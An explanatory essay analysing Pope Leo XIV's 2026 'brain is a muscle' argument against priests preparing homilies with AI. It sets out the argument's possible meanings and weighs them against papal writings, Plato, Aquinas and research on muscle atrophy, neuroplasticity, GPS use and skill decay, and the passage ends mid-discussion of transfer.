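# Pope Leo XIV's "brain is a muscle" argument against AI-written homilies

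## What did the Pope say, and what does his argument claim?

The "brain is a muscle" argument is one of two reasons Pope Leo XIV gave in February 2026 for asking Catholic priests not to prepare their homilies with artificial intelligence. A homily is the talk, usually on the day's Scripture readings, that a priest or deacon gives during Mass. The AI in question is generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or other content on request. Leo, a Chicagoan who became pope in May 2025, argued that intelligence needs some exercise, as muscles do, or people will lose it. The argument's name is shorthand, since he never explicitly said that the brain is a muscle, and his actual wording matters.

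### The meeting

Pope Leo XIV spoke on Thursday 19 February 2026, the day after Ash Wednesday, to the clergy of the Diocese of Rome, who are his own priests because the pope is also Bishop of Rome. The official English text, Leo XIV (2026), in *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, opens with his address in the Vatican's Paul VI Hall about rekindling a tired ministry. The address covers parish life, young people and cooperation between parishes, and doesn't mention AI. Mancini (2026), in *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies*, reported for the Catholic agency EWTN News that a question session followed off camera. Cardinal Baldo Reina, the Pope's vicar for the diocese, said that far more priests had wanted to ask questions than time allowed, and that four would speak, one for each age group.

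The second of the four was Fr Giacomo Pavanello, whose parish in the Magliana district has about 40,000 inhabitants. He asked how priests can reach a "postmodern culture" in a big city that is pushing religion to its margins, without returning to old methods, and what their priority should be. He did not mention AI. Most of Leo's answer was about getting to know people. Leo had lived in Rome in the 1980s and again for twelve years from 2000, and each time he came back he found the city had changed. He said a priest who changes parish cannot assume that what worked in the last one will work in the next.

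He brought up AI and the internet only after that, as a reality that reaches priests whether they want it or not. He introduced the remark about homilies with "incidentally" (in Italian, *tra parentesi*, literally "in brackets"). The aside takes up a short paragraph in some eleven pages of printed dialogue, and he then moved on to prayer and to priests who count their followers on TikTok. He was also improvising in Italian, which is not his first language. Three days later he joked to a community of Salesians, a religious order, that he might join their Italian classes. Any single word of the aside is therefore limited evidence of what he meant.

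### The wording, and what the press made of it

In the official English text, Leo XIV says, "I invite you to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence". His reason is that muscles die if we do not use them, the brain also needs use, and so intelligence "needs to be exercised a little so as not to lose this ability".

The Italian original, published in the Holy See's official journal, *Acta Apostolicae Sedis* (2026), agrees with the English on the points that matter. The verb *muoiono*, "they die", refers to the muscles, while the phrase about intelligence is *per non perdere questa capacità*, "so as not to lose this ability". The Italian also includes the word *anche*, "too", which the English omits. It says that the brain needs use, so our intelligence too needs exercise, which leaves a short step between the organ and the ability.

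A slightly different English version spread more widely. In *Pope in dialogue with Rome's priests*, a Vatican News article, Cernuzio (2026) kept the "also", used "capacity" instead of "ability", and split the sentence in two after the mention of muscles. He also changed the tone around the quotation. The transcript contains an invitation, but Cernuzio writes that the Pope "warned against" the temptation, under a subheading that begins with "No".

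None of these versions has Leo saying that intelligence or the brain dies. However, L'Unione Sarda's *The Pope to Roman priests*, which relied on people who had been in the room, reports that he said "the brain dies if we don't move it" and adds that he was joking, though not entirely. The line is easy to misremember because he mentioned the muscles and the brain in one long sentence. The official transcript is probably more reliable. It keeps a sentence about the "true homily" that changes direction partway through, which suggests that nobody edited it much.

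The coverage also drifted from describing an invitation to describing an order. CTV News wrote that the Pope "advised against" using AI, and National Catholic Reporter that he "urged" priests not to. IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Priests Against ChatGPT Sermons and TikTok Fame* called the remark a "directive" and a "direct, practical instruction". Wilkins's headline, *Pope Implores Priests to Stop Writing Sermons Using ChatGPT*, includes a product that Leo never named. By late April, Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (2026) had reduced the episode to the Pope telling priests not to use AI for homilies. The priest who described the meeting to Mancini was closer to the transcript on this point, saying that the Pope "invited us". But he also reported that Leo asked them to use their brains "more" and said he now sees and hears of priests using AI for homilies, neither of which is in the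 transcript.

Leo's remark about homilies is an invitation, not a rule, though a pope's invitation to his own priests carries more weight than a friendly tip, and "temptation" is a loaded word among clergy. The same issue of the Vatican's journal opens with a rule, a signed papal order that abolishes a committee for World Children's Day. The order has numbered articles and a clause on when it takes effect. The remark about homilies has no such clause and no penalty. It is also broader in one respect than most of the headlines, because Leo's verb was "prepare" and theirs was usually "write". A priest who asks AI for a commentary on a hard verse is using it to prepare, even if he writes every word himself.

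Leo's second reason was that a true homily shares the priest's faith, which AI will never be able to do. He called this the most important part.

### The argument step by step

The muscle argument went by in one breath, and most of its steps went unspoken. Written out, it comes to something like this:

1. Muscles die if people do not use them.
2. Intelligence resembles muscle in this respect: people who do not exercise it lose it.
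3. Preparing a homily exercises a priest's intelligence.
4. A priest who prepares his homilies with AI skips that exercise.
5. Nothing else in his week makes up for it.
6. So a priest who prepares his homilies with AI will lose an ability.

Add that the ability is worth keeping, and the advice to resist follows.

Leo stated the first step and came close to stating the second. The sixth is the outcome he feared. The third, fourth and fifth are a reconstruction, though the argument seems to need them. In the first step, "die" loosely means "waste away". The conclusion depends on whether the second step is true of minds, so it would be unaffected if muscles behaved quite differently. The comparison with muscles makes the second step vivid but isn't evidence for it.

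Step 4 depends on what "with AI" covers. Someone who only uses AI to check when a prophet lived still does almost all the mental exercise, most of which they would skip if they pasted in the readings and preached the output.

Step 5 is the easiest to overlook and perhaps the weakest. A parish priest also hears confessions, sits with bereaved families and deals with builders about roof repairs. If intelligence needs only "a little" exercise, as Leo put it, this work may well provide enough. But it doesn't give him practice at composing homilies. Step 5 is therefore fairly plausible if the conclusion is about a narrow ability, such as writing homilies, but much less so if it is about intelligence in general. The main reason to distinguish the argument's possible meanings is that the more alarming ones are less plausible.

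Another story from the same meeting shows that Leo XIV also worries about priests who stop studying, with or without AI. Answering the third question, on friendship among priests, he recalled a man who said he had not opened a book since leaving the seminary. Leo called this sad for the faithful, "who have to listen to God knows what".

### Four things the argument could mean

The muscle image conflates four ideas. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a note, a map or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work of a task. It isn't harmful in itself, and nobody objects when a priest offloads his memory by preaching from notes. Skill decay is the decline of a learned skill during a period without practice, whatever the cause. A priest who returns to the pulpit after a year of illness may suffer from it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, because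 a tool now does the work. Failure to acquire means never building the skill, because a tool did the work that would have been practice.

With those terms in hand, Leo's sentence could be making any of four claims:

- (a) A priest who stops writing homilies gets worse at writing them.
- (b) A young priest who starts with AI never learns to write them.
- (c) A priest who hands this work to AI suffers a decline in his general powers of thought.
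- (d) The brain itself changes.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A violinist who gives up the instrument will play badly after ten years but may be as sharp as ever at everything else, which would make (a) true without (c). Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for another, and treating it that way causes a good deal of confusion.

Claim (a) is the most modest, and it fits the Pope's remarks, which were about homilies. When AI is the reason a priest stops writing them, it is a claim about deskilling. To test it, researchers would take priests who have written their own homilies for years, have some of them hand the work to AI for several months, and then ask all of them to write one alone. Judges who did not know which priests had used AI would score these homilies. The test has to measure unaided performance because a priest could produce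 excellent homilies with AI while his own ability declines. Ideally the study would be a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI, because priests who choose to use it may already be busier or less fond of writing. A third group that stopped preaching for a while would show whether using AI affects ability differently from an ordinary break.

Leo's remark surely covers (b) in spirit, although his words, read strictly, leave it out, since nobody can lose an ability he never had. He had noted earlier that morning that most of the diocese's younger priests were in the hall. A test of (b) should compare beginners who use AI with similar beginners who learned without it, again with everyone working unaided at the end. Comparing a beginner with his own past would mislead, because a seminarian who uses AI throughout his training may well improve a little and still finish far behind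 where he would otherwise have been.

Grammatically, (c) is the best reading of what he said, because "this ability" refers back to "intelligence". He had used similarly broad terms in January, in a message from the Holy See Press Office (2026) which refers to eroding our cognitive, emotional and communicative capacities. But (c) is far harder to establish. Researchers would need to find a decline on tasks that look nothing like a homily, such as reasoning puzzles or remembering an argument, and they would probably have to follow people for years. Claim (c) also raises the question of transfer, the improvement that practice at one task brings to a different task. If writing homilies never made a priest better at anything else, it is not obvious why stopping should make him worse at anything else. A survey showing that heavy AI users score lower on tests of thinking would fit (c), but it would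 fit equally well with the reverse explanation, that people who find thinking a strain use AI more often.

The official wording barely supports (d). "The brain needs to be used" could be a remark about anatomy, but in everyday speech it usually means "think". In L'Unione Sarda's version, where the brain dies, (d) is the plain meaning, so the difference between the two reports matters. Testing (d) would require brain scans of the same people before and after months of AI use, along with scans of people who didn't use AI. A recording made while someone is using a chatbot isn't enough on its own. It may show less brain activity at that moment, which is roughly what one would expect when someone is doing less, but it doesn't show whether any change lasts. All learning alters the brain in some way, so in its weakest form (d) is true of almost anything a priest might take up or give up. Even a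 lasting change would support Leo's warning only if the person also got worse at something.

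## Where does the idea come from in the Pope's other statements and in older thought?

The muscle remark was a brief spoken version of a point Leo XIV had put in writing less than four weeks earlier. *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications, signed on 24 January 2026, includes a section headed "Do not renounce your ability to think". He begins it with social media algorithms, which he says reward quick emotions and penalise the slower effort to understand. Treating AI as an all-knowing friend, he writes, makes matters worse. He grants that AI can help with communication tasks, but warns that people who choose to avoid the effort of thinking for themselves and settle for "artificial statistical compilations" put their cognitive, emotional and communication skills at risk "in the long run".

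That sentence is more careful than the one about muscles. Leo describes a slow threat rather than a certainty, though he doesn't say how slow. He also blames the decision to avoid effort, not the tool, so someone who asks a chatbot for objections to his draft and then works to answer them isn't obviously doing what Leo warns against. But the list of things at risk is very long and includes emotional skills, which makes this the widest form of the claim about general powers of thought. Leo cites no research on AI and skill. The "abundant evidence" he mentions is for the effects of social media algorithms, and the message's only footnote is to Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop.

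A little further on he compares surrendering our mental capacities to machines with burying our talents. In the parable he alludes to, from Matthew's Gospel, a servant buries his master's money and later hands back exactly what he received. The master is angry because the servant did nothing with it. So even in January Leo had two complaints about unused abilities. One is that they fade, which is the only part that needs evidence from psychology. The other is that leaving them idle is wrong whether or not they fade.

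### Study for life

At the February meeting, Leo XIV also told the priests that study must be "permanent and continuous". He gave the bad example of a priest who had not opened a book since the seminary, and the good example of a group of priests in Chicago who had agreed on their ordination day to meet once a month. At each meeting they prayed and then studied, discussing an article that one of them had chosen and sent round for everyone to read beforehand. When Leo got to know the group, one member was 93 and the survivors were still meeting.

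The man who never opened a book may have written all his homilies himself. That would have given him weekly mental exercise, but Leo still thought he was failing his parishioners because he had stopped taking anything in. The Chicago priests present the opposite difficulty. Suppose one of them drafts his homilies with AI but comes each month having read a demanding article and ready to argue about it. He is exercising his intelligence a good deal, though not his ability to compose a homily.

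### The encyclical on learning and work

Leo XIV (2026) treats the subject most carefully in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching and carries far more authority than an answer to an audience question. Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour, according to the Vatican press bulletin *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

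In paragraph 139 Leo blames the spread of digital media for fatigue, boredom and apathy about the effort it takes to seek the truth. In paragraph 140 he writes that AI's quick, easy answers and summaries risk "extinguishing the desire to ask questions". He recommends restraint, and wants teachers to help people decide when not to use AI at all. He again uses the word "temptation", this time for the promise of a perfect machine that makes human thought seem superfluous.

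None of the four readings of the muscle remark covers a loss of curiosity, because wanting to do something is different from being able to do it. A retired chess player may have lost all interest in the game and still beat most opponents. Muscles are also a poor comparison for desire, since a leg in plaster weakens however much its owner wants to walk. Researchers would have to measure the two kinds of loss differently. A test of unaided performance shows what people can do when asked, and it could miss a loss of curiosity completely. To detect that, researchers would have to watch whether people ask anything further when left alone with an adequate answer. The two losses may be connected, since people who stop wanting to ask questions will presumably get less practice at it, but Leo doesn't spell out that connection.

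In paragraph 150, Leo quotes a warning that AI, as people now use it, can "paradoxically de-skill workers", put them under automatic monitoring and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks. The warning comes from *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued under Pope Francis, about four months before Leo's election.

The departments' passage on de-skilling resembles the muscle argument, but it gives a different cause. The departments object that employers and designers organise work so that workers have to adapt to the speed and demands of machines, when the machines should have been designed to support the workers. A parish priest who uses ChatGPT to write a homily doesn't have to keep pace with a machine, and he can stop using it. "De-skill" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that workers lose an ability or only that their jobs stop requiring it. The passage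 is weak evidence about generative AI because its footnote cites a 2019 speech by Francis and his 2015 encyclical on the environment, both of which are older than ChatGPT.

The Vatican note comes closer to the homily question in its pages on education, which Leo does not quote in paragraph 150. There the two departments warn that extensive use of AI could erode students' ability "to perform some skills independently". They add that many AI systems supply answers instead of prompting students to work out answers or write text for themselves. A footnote quotes 2023 guidance from UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, which observed that people often associate writing with structuring thought, and that some experts call using generative AI to produce text "writing without thinking". If those experts are right, a priest who starts from an AI outline skips an important part of the exercise,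 even if he then writes every sentence himself. But UNESCO left the question open, and asked whether people could hand the basic work to AI and concentrate on higher-order thinking.

The two departments also write that AI can enhance workers' expertise and give students immediate feedback, and that it should assist human judgment without replacing it.

When Leo writes or speaks about an individual using AI, he nearly always traces the harm to avoiding effort. The passage about workers is an exception, because the people it describes may be making every effort their jobs allow. He is less consistent about what the person stands to lose, which is a broad set of skills in January, intelligence in February and the desire to ask questions in May. The muscle image suits a particular skill best, because people plainly build skills through practice.

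### Plato on slow learning and on writing

Leo supports his point about questions by citing the *Seventh Letter*, which is attributed to Plato, although scholars dispute whether he wrote it. Much of the letter concerns Dionysius, the ruler of Syracuse, who heard Plato explain his philosophy once and decided that he knew enough. Plato had heard that Dionysius later wrote a treatise presenting the ideas as his own.

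Plato replies, in R. G. Bury's translation in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 9* (1929), that nobody can understand the deepest subjects that way. A student has to spend a long time investigating, comparing names, definitions and perceptions, and asking and answering questions without envy. The light of understanding breaks out only after this, and with difficulty. Leo's paraphrase, in which people strike ideas together like flint until a spark catches, is fair to the general idea. But the spark comes from an earlier passage of the letter than the one he cites, and flint appears in neither passage of Bury's translation.

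Dionysius skipped the work that would have given him understanding, so he failed to acquire it rather than losing it. The letter conflicts with the muscle remark on whether understanding lasts. Plato writes that the light, once kindled, "nourishes itself", and that there is no fear of forgetting the truth once the soul has grasped it. The letter therefore supports Leo's worry about a seminarian who uses AI from the start. It is more reassuring about a preacher who takes it up at sixty, although Plato had philosophical truth in mind, not the craft of preaching. The letter is also awkward to cite against AI in particular, because Plato adds that a serious man avoids writing about serious subjects at all, which would count against a priest who types out his own homily.

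Plato's *Phaedrus*, which the Perseus digital library has in English, comes much closer to the muscle remark. In it, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented writing, among other things. Theuth promises King Thamus that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus answers that the inventor of an art is not the best judge of its usefulness. He says writing will produce forgetfulness, because those who learn it "will not practice their memory" and will rely on marks outside themselves. They will also read a great deal without instruction, and so seem to know many things while remaining mostly ignorant.

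Thamus predicts that people who rely on writing to remember things will get worse at remembering through disuse, and that readers will mistake access to information for knowledge. A priest could make that mistake by preaching a fluent AI text on a passage he has never puzzled over, even without losing any ability.

People often cite this story to mock worries about new technology, since writing turned out rather well. Thamus could still have been right that writing would weaken memory but wrong that it would do more harm than good. Readers may be worse than their ancestors at reciting long poems from memory but better at almost everything that depends on keeping records. Similarly, evidence that priests lose a skill when AI writes their homilies would not settle whether the skill is worth keeping, which is a separate premise of Leo's argument.

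The story is a myth, not evidence. When Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian tales, Socrates replies that what matters is whether the tale is true. He also allows that writing can store reminders for the forgetfulness of old age. He complains that written words, like figures in a painting, keep silent or repeat themselves when someone questions them. That complaint doesn't fit chatbots well, because they do reply to questions. A priest could in principle use one for the kind of questioning and answering that the *Seventh Letter* recommends.

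### Aquinas on how an unused habit fades

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, asked nearly the same question as Leo, but his answer has nothing to do with unused abilities wasting away. Leo cites Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* in *Magnifica Humanitas* when discussing grace, but not in the passages on learning and work, and he didn't mention Aquinas to the priests in February. He may not have drawn on Aquinas for this argument.

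In the third article of *Question 53. How habits are corrupted or diminished*, a part of the *Summa* that New Advent publishes in English, Aquinas asks whether a habit weakens merely because its owner stops using it. By a "habit" he means a settled disposition that makes someone ready to act or judge well, such as a virtue or the mastery of a science. Skill at preaching would presumably count. He takes seriously the objection that disuse can't weaken a habit, because every change needs a cause and disuse is only the absence of action.

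Aquinas answers that something can cause a change directly, as fire heats a room, or indirectly, by removing whatever was preventing the change. He argues that only something contrary to a habit can destroy it directly, as false reasoning can destroy knowledge or passion can destroy a virtue. Exercising a habit holds these contrary forces back, so disuse damages the habit indirectly, by leaving them unopposed. In the case of the intellect, "strange fancies" arise in the imagination, some of them opposed to what the person knows. Unless he cuts them off by using the habit frequently, he becomes less fit to judge well and may end up inclined to judge the opposite way.

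In the everyday picture, a muscle wastes from lack of work alone, but Aquinas thinks disuse weakens a habit only when something else is gradually undermining it. He also thinks that some knowledge, such as our grasp of the first principles of reasoning, can never be forgotten, and that the intellect itself is incorruptible. He explains ordinary forgetting by saying that knowledge also depends on lower powers tied to the body, including imagination, which change with time.

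The muscle comparison and Aquinas's account lead to different expectations about two priests who stop writing homilies. One spends the time reading Augustine, while the other skims whatever the chatbot produces and preaches it unchecked. If the skill is like a muscle, both should lose about the same amount of it, since both have stopped writing. On Aquinas's account, what they do instead also matters. The priest who skims should do worse, because he is taking in loose arguments and no longer practising the judgment that would catch them.

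Aquinas does compare the growth of habits with that of the body. In the preceding question (in Latin and English at aquinas.cc), he writes that repeated acts build up a habit as repeated meals build up an animal, although no single mouthful makes a visible difference. But the act has to match the strength of the habit, and one that falls short tends to weaken the habit even though the person is still using it. Leo asked his priests only to exercise their intelligence "a little". A priest who has preached well for thirty years and now touches up an AI draft every Saturday is doing that much, but on Aquinas's view he may be getting worse at preaching.

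## Does an unused mind weaken as an unused muscle does?

Leo was nearly right about muscles. Unused muscles waste faster than most people would guess, but they don't normally die, and they usually grow back.

### What disuse does to a muscle

The body constantly builds and breaks down muscle protein, and a muscle keeps its size while the two stay in balance. Rudrappa, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Human Skeletal Muscle Disuse Atrophy*, report that disuse slows the building by about 30 to 50 per cent. It is less clear whether disuse also speeds up the breakdown. The reviewers knew of only one study that had measured this directly, and it found no increase in volunteers on 21 days of bed rest. So an idle muscle seems to shrink mainly because the body replaces less of the protein it loses.

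*The time course of disuse muscle atrophy of the lower limb* (Hardy, Inns and colleagues, 2022) covers 12 studies in which healthy volunteers stayed in bed or kept one leg off the ground. The quadriceps, at the front of the thigh, lost about 5 per cent of its volume in one week, 6.5 per cent in two, 9.1 per cent in four and 14.4 per cent in eight, so the loss slows over time. Most of the studies have some risk of bias, mainly because the people who measured the scans were not blinded.

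Unused muscles lose strength faster than size. In one experiment that Rudrappa and colleagues cite, the quadriceps lost about 8 per cent of its cross-section but 23 per cent of its strength after two weeks of immobilisation. The gap looks proportionally wider in the arms. *Quantifying the Toll of Disuse* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), estimates that they lose 3.4 per cent of their muscle mass and 18 per cent of their strength after about three weeks, but rates the evidence as very uncertain.

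When a muscle goes unused, its long cells, called fibres, get thinner, but their number stays about the same. Sayed, Hibbert and colleagues (2023) are "fairly confident" of this in *The Structural Adaptations That Mediate Disuse-Induced Atrophy of Skeletal Muscle*, although all the counts come from animals. One study reported that rats lost 24 per cent of the fibres in a calf muscle, but Sayed and colleagues suspect that the experimenters cut their sample from a place that gave a misleading count. Fibres can die when the nerve supplying them is damaged, but Sayed and colleagues write that this happens "rarely, if ever" in ordinary disuse.

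Young people regain unused muscle fairly quickly. In *Repeated Disuse Atrophy Imprints a Molecular Memory in Skeletal Muscle*, Turner, Raastad and colleagues (2026) had ten young adults in Oslo wear a knee brace and use crutches for two weeks. A large muscle on the outside of the thigh lost 9 per cent of its cross-section, and the volunteers lost 12 to 14 per cent of their strength at two of the three knee angles tested. Both size and strength returned to normal after about seven weeks of ordinary life without special training. Training can speed recovery. The review *Relative Neuroadaptive Effect of Resistance Training along the Descending Neuroaxis* describes an experiment in which both young and older men regained their strength with four weeks of exercises after two weeks of immobilisation. Age may still matter, since Turner and colleagues also report that young rats regained their lost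 muscle and aged rats did not.

*Skeletal muscle memory*, a 2025 review by Pérez-Castillo, Ruiz-Caride and colleagues, presents evidence that muscle grows back more readily in people who have trained before. One theory, still disputed, is that this may be because fibres keep the extra cell nuclei they gained in training. *Myonuclear permanence in skeletal muscle memory*, a 2022 meta-analysis, reports about 10 per cent fewer nuclei per fibre after atrophy.

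Muscle loss from disuse is local, which is the biggest problem for Leo's argument. Turner and colleagues' volunteers lost muscle in the braced leg, while the thigh muscles of the other leg kept their size. If minds worked like that, a priest who stopped writing homilies would get worse at writing them, as claim (a) says, but his other abilities would stay the same. The muscle comparison supports claim (c), that his general powers of thought would decline, only if intelligence works like a single muscle and homilies are a large part of its exercise.

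### Practice and the brain

Brains do change with practice. The best-known evidence comes from London taxi drivers, who must memorise some 25,000 streets ("the Knowledge") to get a licence. Eleanor Maguire, a neuroscientist at University College London, and her colleagues published the first scans in 2000, comparing 16 male drivers with similar men who didn't drive taxis. The drivers had 14.3 years' experience on average, according to Memory Key's *Latest London taxi driver study shows brain changes driven by learning*. The rear part of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that matters for memory and finding one's way, was larger in the drivers, and the front part was smaller. The review *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain* notes that both differences grew with years in the job.

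One set of scans can't show whether the taxi driving or the large rear hippocampus came first. Perhaps men with a large rear hippocampus are good at finding their way, and so become taxi drivers and stay in the job. Researchers call this reverse causation, meaning that the supposed effect is really the cause.

Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, dealt with much of this problem by scanning people before they learned the layout. They recruited 79 male trainee taxi drivers and 31 men who weren't training, and retested those who returned three to four years later. At the start, the groups had similar brains, memories and IQs. By the end, the rear hippocampus had grown in the 39 returning trainees who had qualified, but not in the 20 who had failed or in the men who never trained.

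This is good evidence that learning can change an adult brain, but the trainees who qualified weren't a random group. They had studied for about 35 hours a week, twice as long as the others, and Woollett and Maguire allow that these trainees may have had genes that let their brains change more readily. They had also become worse than the untrained men at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour. The comparison with muscle fails here too, because exercising one leg doesn't normally weaken an arm.

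The trainees were also learning, while Leo worries about people stopping, for which there is less evidence. Woollett and Maguire mention earlier work on retired taxi drivers, whose brains and memory scores showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the changes may reverse once a driver no longer needs to remember the map. *Neuroplasticity* (Draganski, Gaser and colleagues, 2004) gives clearer evidence. It compared 12 people who learned to juggle over three months with 12 who didn't. Two brain areas that process visual movement grew in the jugglers, then shrank part of the way back during three months without practice, much as an unused muscle does.

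Even where claim (d) holds and the brain changes, its size is a poor guide to ability in ordinary people. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* cites two studies of people without special expertise, one with 90 participants, and neither found a link between the size of the hippocampus and skill at navigation. So even if a priest's brain shrank slightly after a year of AI homilies, his preaching might not get noticeably worse.

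### What satellite navigation does to the sense of place

A driver who follows GPS, much like a priest who preaches what a chatbot wrote, gets the job done but skips the mental work that used to be part of it. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in two computer mazes surrounded by landmarks. People can solve such a maze by building a mental map or by memorising a sequence of turns. Drivers who had used GPS more over their lives tended to rely less on mental maps, noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps afterwards.

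These links were weak. The correlations were between about 0.2 and 0.26, so lifetime GPS use accounts for 4 to 7 per cent of the differences between people. Several other measures, such as how quickly people learned the mazes, showed no clear link.

Three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some of the tests, and the correlations were much stronger than before, at 0.52 for map drawing and 0.68 for one of the maze tests. But 13 people is a very small sample. Dahmani and Bohbot list 22 correlations between GPS habits and change over the three years, of which seven were statistically significant, and they warn against strong conclusions.

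Reverse causation is a problem here as well, because people who get lost easily have good reason to buy a GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot think it unlikely. Heavy users in their study didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower than light users did, so they probably weren't compensating for a poor one. But the ratings didn't reliably reflect ability. In one maze they had no clear connection with performance, and in the other, people who rated themselves higher learned faster but did worse on a later test. A driver could have a poor sense of direction, rely on GPS because of it, and still rate himself highly. *How is GPS used?* (2024), by contrast, reports that people who depend on GPS describe their sense of direction as worse.

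So GPS probably weakens people's ability to find their way unaided somewhat, but the evidence isn't strong. The suspected harm is also narrow. The 13 returning drivers took standard tests of verbal memory, visual memory and non-verbal reasoning both times, and their average scores hadn't changed.

### How learned skills fade

People get worse at skills they don't practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, is the usual reference on skill decay. It covers experiments that trained people at a task, left them without practice and tested them again. The longer people went without practice, the worse they did. After more than a year, the average loss was about 1.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which puts the average person below roughly nine in ten of the scores from the end of training.

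Without practice, physical skills held up better than mental ones, and tasks that reward speed held up better than tasks that reward accuracy. This fits the everyday observation that people can still ride a bicycle after twenty years but can't do the calculus they once knew. Writing a homily is almost entirely mental and doesn't reward speed, so it is probably one of the skills that fade faster.

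The 1.4 figure may overstate the loss for a preacher with thirty years' experience, because participants in such experiments have often learned an unfamiliar task over a few hours or days. Knowledge acquired over years lasts much better. *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore* (Bahrick, 1984) reports tests of 733 people who had studied Spanish at school or college up to fifty years earlier, most of whom had hardly used it since. They forgot a good deal in the first three to six years but retained the rest for decades, and those who had learned more Spanish to begin with kept more. An experienced priest who hands his homilies to AI may therefore lose some fluency fairly soon but keep most of the underlying craft, while a newly ordained priest has less to keep.

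People also relearn things faster than they first learned them. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of nonsense syllables, waiting until he could no longer recite them, and timing how long he took to learn them again. In this respect skills behave like the retrained muscles Pérez-Castillo and colleagues describe, though presumably for different reasons. This is also a reason to doubt the word "lose" in Leo's warning. A priest whose homilies have become stiff and awkward after a year with a chatbot may be back to his old standard by the fourth or fifth attempt.

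Leo asked only for "a little" practice, but the amount needed seems to depend heavily on the skill. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which nurses practised heart massage every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. At the end, 58 per cent of the monthly group could do it excellently, compared with 26 per cent of those who had practised every three months and 15 per cent of the yearly group. No comparable trial exists for homilies, so it is unclear whether a priest who writes one in four himself gets enough practice to maintain the skill.

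Psychologists have also disagreed about whether disuse causes forgetting, and one side's view is close to Aquinas's. In *Forgetting and the Law of Disuse*, McGeoch (1932) objected that the passing of time explains nothing by itself. Iron rusts over time, but oxygen causes the rust. He thought people forget mainly because other things they learn interfere. Later psychologists accept interference as one cause of forgetting, so Aquinas may have been partly right that what a priest does instead of writing matters.

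### Does general ability decline?

Claim (c) depends on a broader loss than those described above. Psychologists often divide general ability into fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill). Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, note that fluid ability peaks in early adulthood and then falls, while knowledge holds steady or grows well into old age. A priest of sixty will therefore probably be slower with a new kind of puzzle than he was at thirty, whether or not he writes his own homilies, and a study that followed AI users for ten years without a comparison group would record a decline that AI didn't cause. Jolakoski and colleagues also conclude that research on AI users hasn't yet established any lasting decline after the AI is taken away.

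Retirement is the nearest thing to an experiment in giving up mental work. *Mental Retirement* (Rohwedder and Willis, 2010) compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and 11 other European countries, using a test in which people hear ten words and repeat as many as they can, immediately and again a few minutes later. Scores were lower in countries where more people of that age had stopped working. Failing memory may itself lead people to retire early, so the paper used differences in national pension rules, which push people into retirement at certain ages regardless of their memory. It concluded that retiring early harms memory substantially.

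Other researchers have disagreed. Countries differ in schooling and health as well as pensions. In *The Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Functioning*, Coe, von Gaudecker and colleagues (2012) studied only workers in the United States, using the early-retirement offers that some employers make. They found that retirement had no clear effect on white-collar workers, and that blue-collar workers, if anything, did better the longer they had been retired.

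The most interesting result for claim (c) comes from *Effect of retirement on cognitive function* (Xue, Cadar and colleagues, 2018), which followed 3,433 British civil servants through the years before and after they retired. Their memory for words declined 38 per cent faster after retirement than before it, but the trends in their abstract reasoning and verbal fluency didn't change. People who give up an entire job may lose something, but it isn't obviously intelligence, and a priest who uses AI for his homilies gives up only a few hours of work a week.

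If anything, evidence about technology use counts against the comparison with muscle. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) pooled 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. If machines that save mental effort generally weakened the mind, we would expect a higher risk.

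This doesn't show that technology protects anyone. Older people often give up computers and phones because their memory is already failing, which would produce the same pattern. People with more money and schooling also tend to have both better technology and better health. Studies can adjust for these factors but rarely remove their effects completely. Using technology in general also differs from having a chatbot write for you. An eighty-year-old who learns to use video calls is doing something new and quite hard, so part of the benefit, if it is real, may come from mental exercise. Benge and Scullin's result is a good reason to distrust sweeping claims of digital decline, but it is little evidence of what happens to a priest who stops writing his own homilies.

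### Does exercising one ability strengthen the others?

If writing homilies does exercise the mind, there is still the question of transfer, which is whether it strengthens anything besides homily writing. A man who builds strong legs on a bicycle can use them to climb stairs, and for a long time educators believed that the mind worked the same way, a doctrine known as formal discipline. In 1828 the faculty of Yale College defended compulsory Latin and Greek partly on the grounds that education should supply "the discipline and the furniture of the mind", and they thought discipline the more important. On this view, the effort of learning Latin strengthens a pupil's reasoning for every other purpose, so it hardly matters whether he ever uses the Latin.

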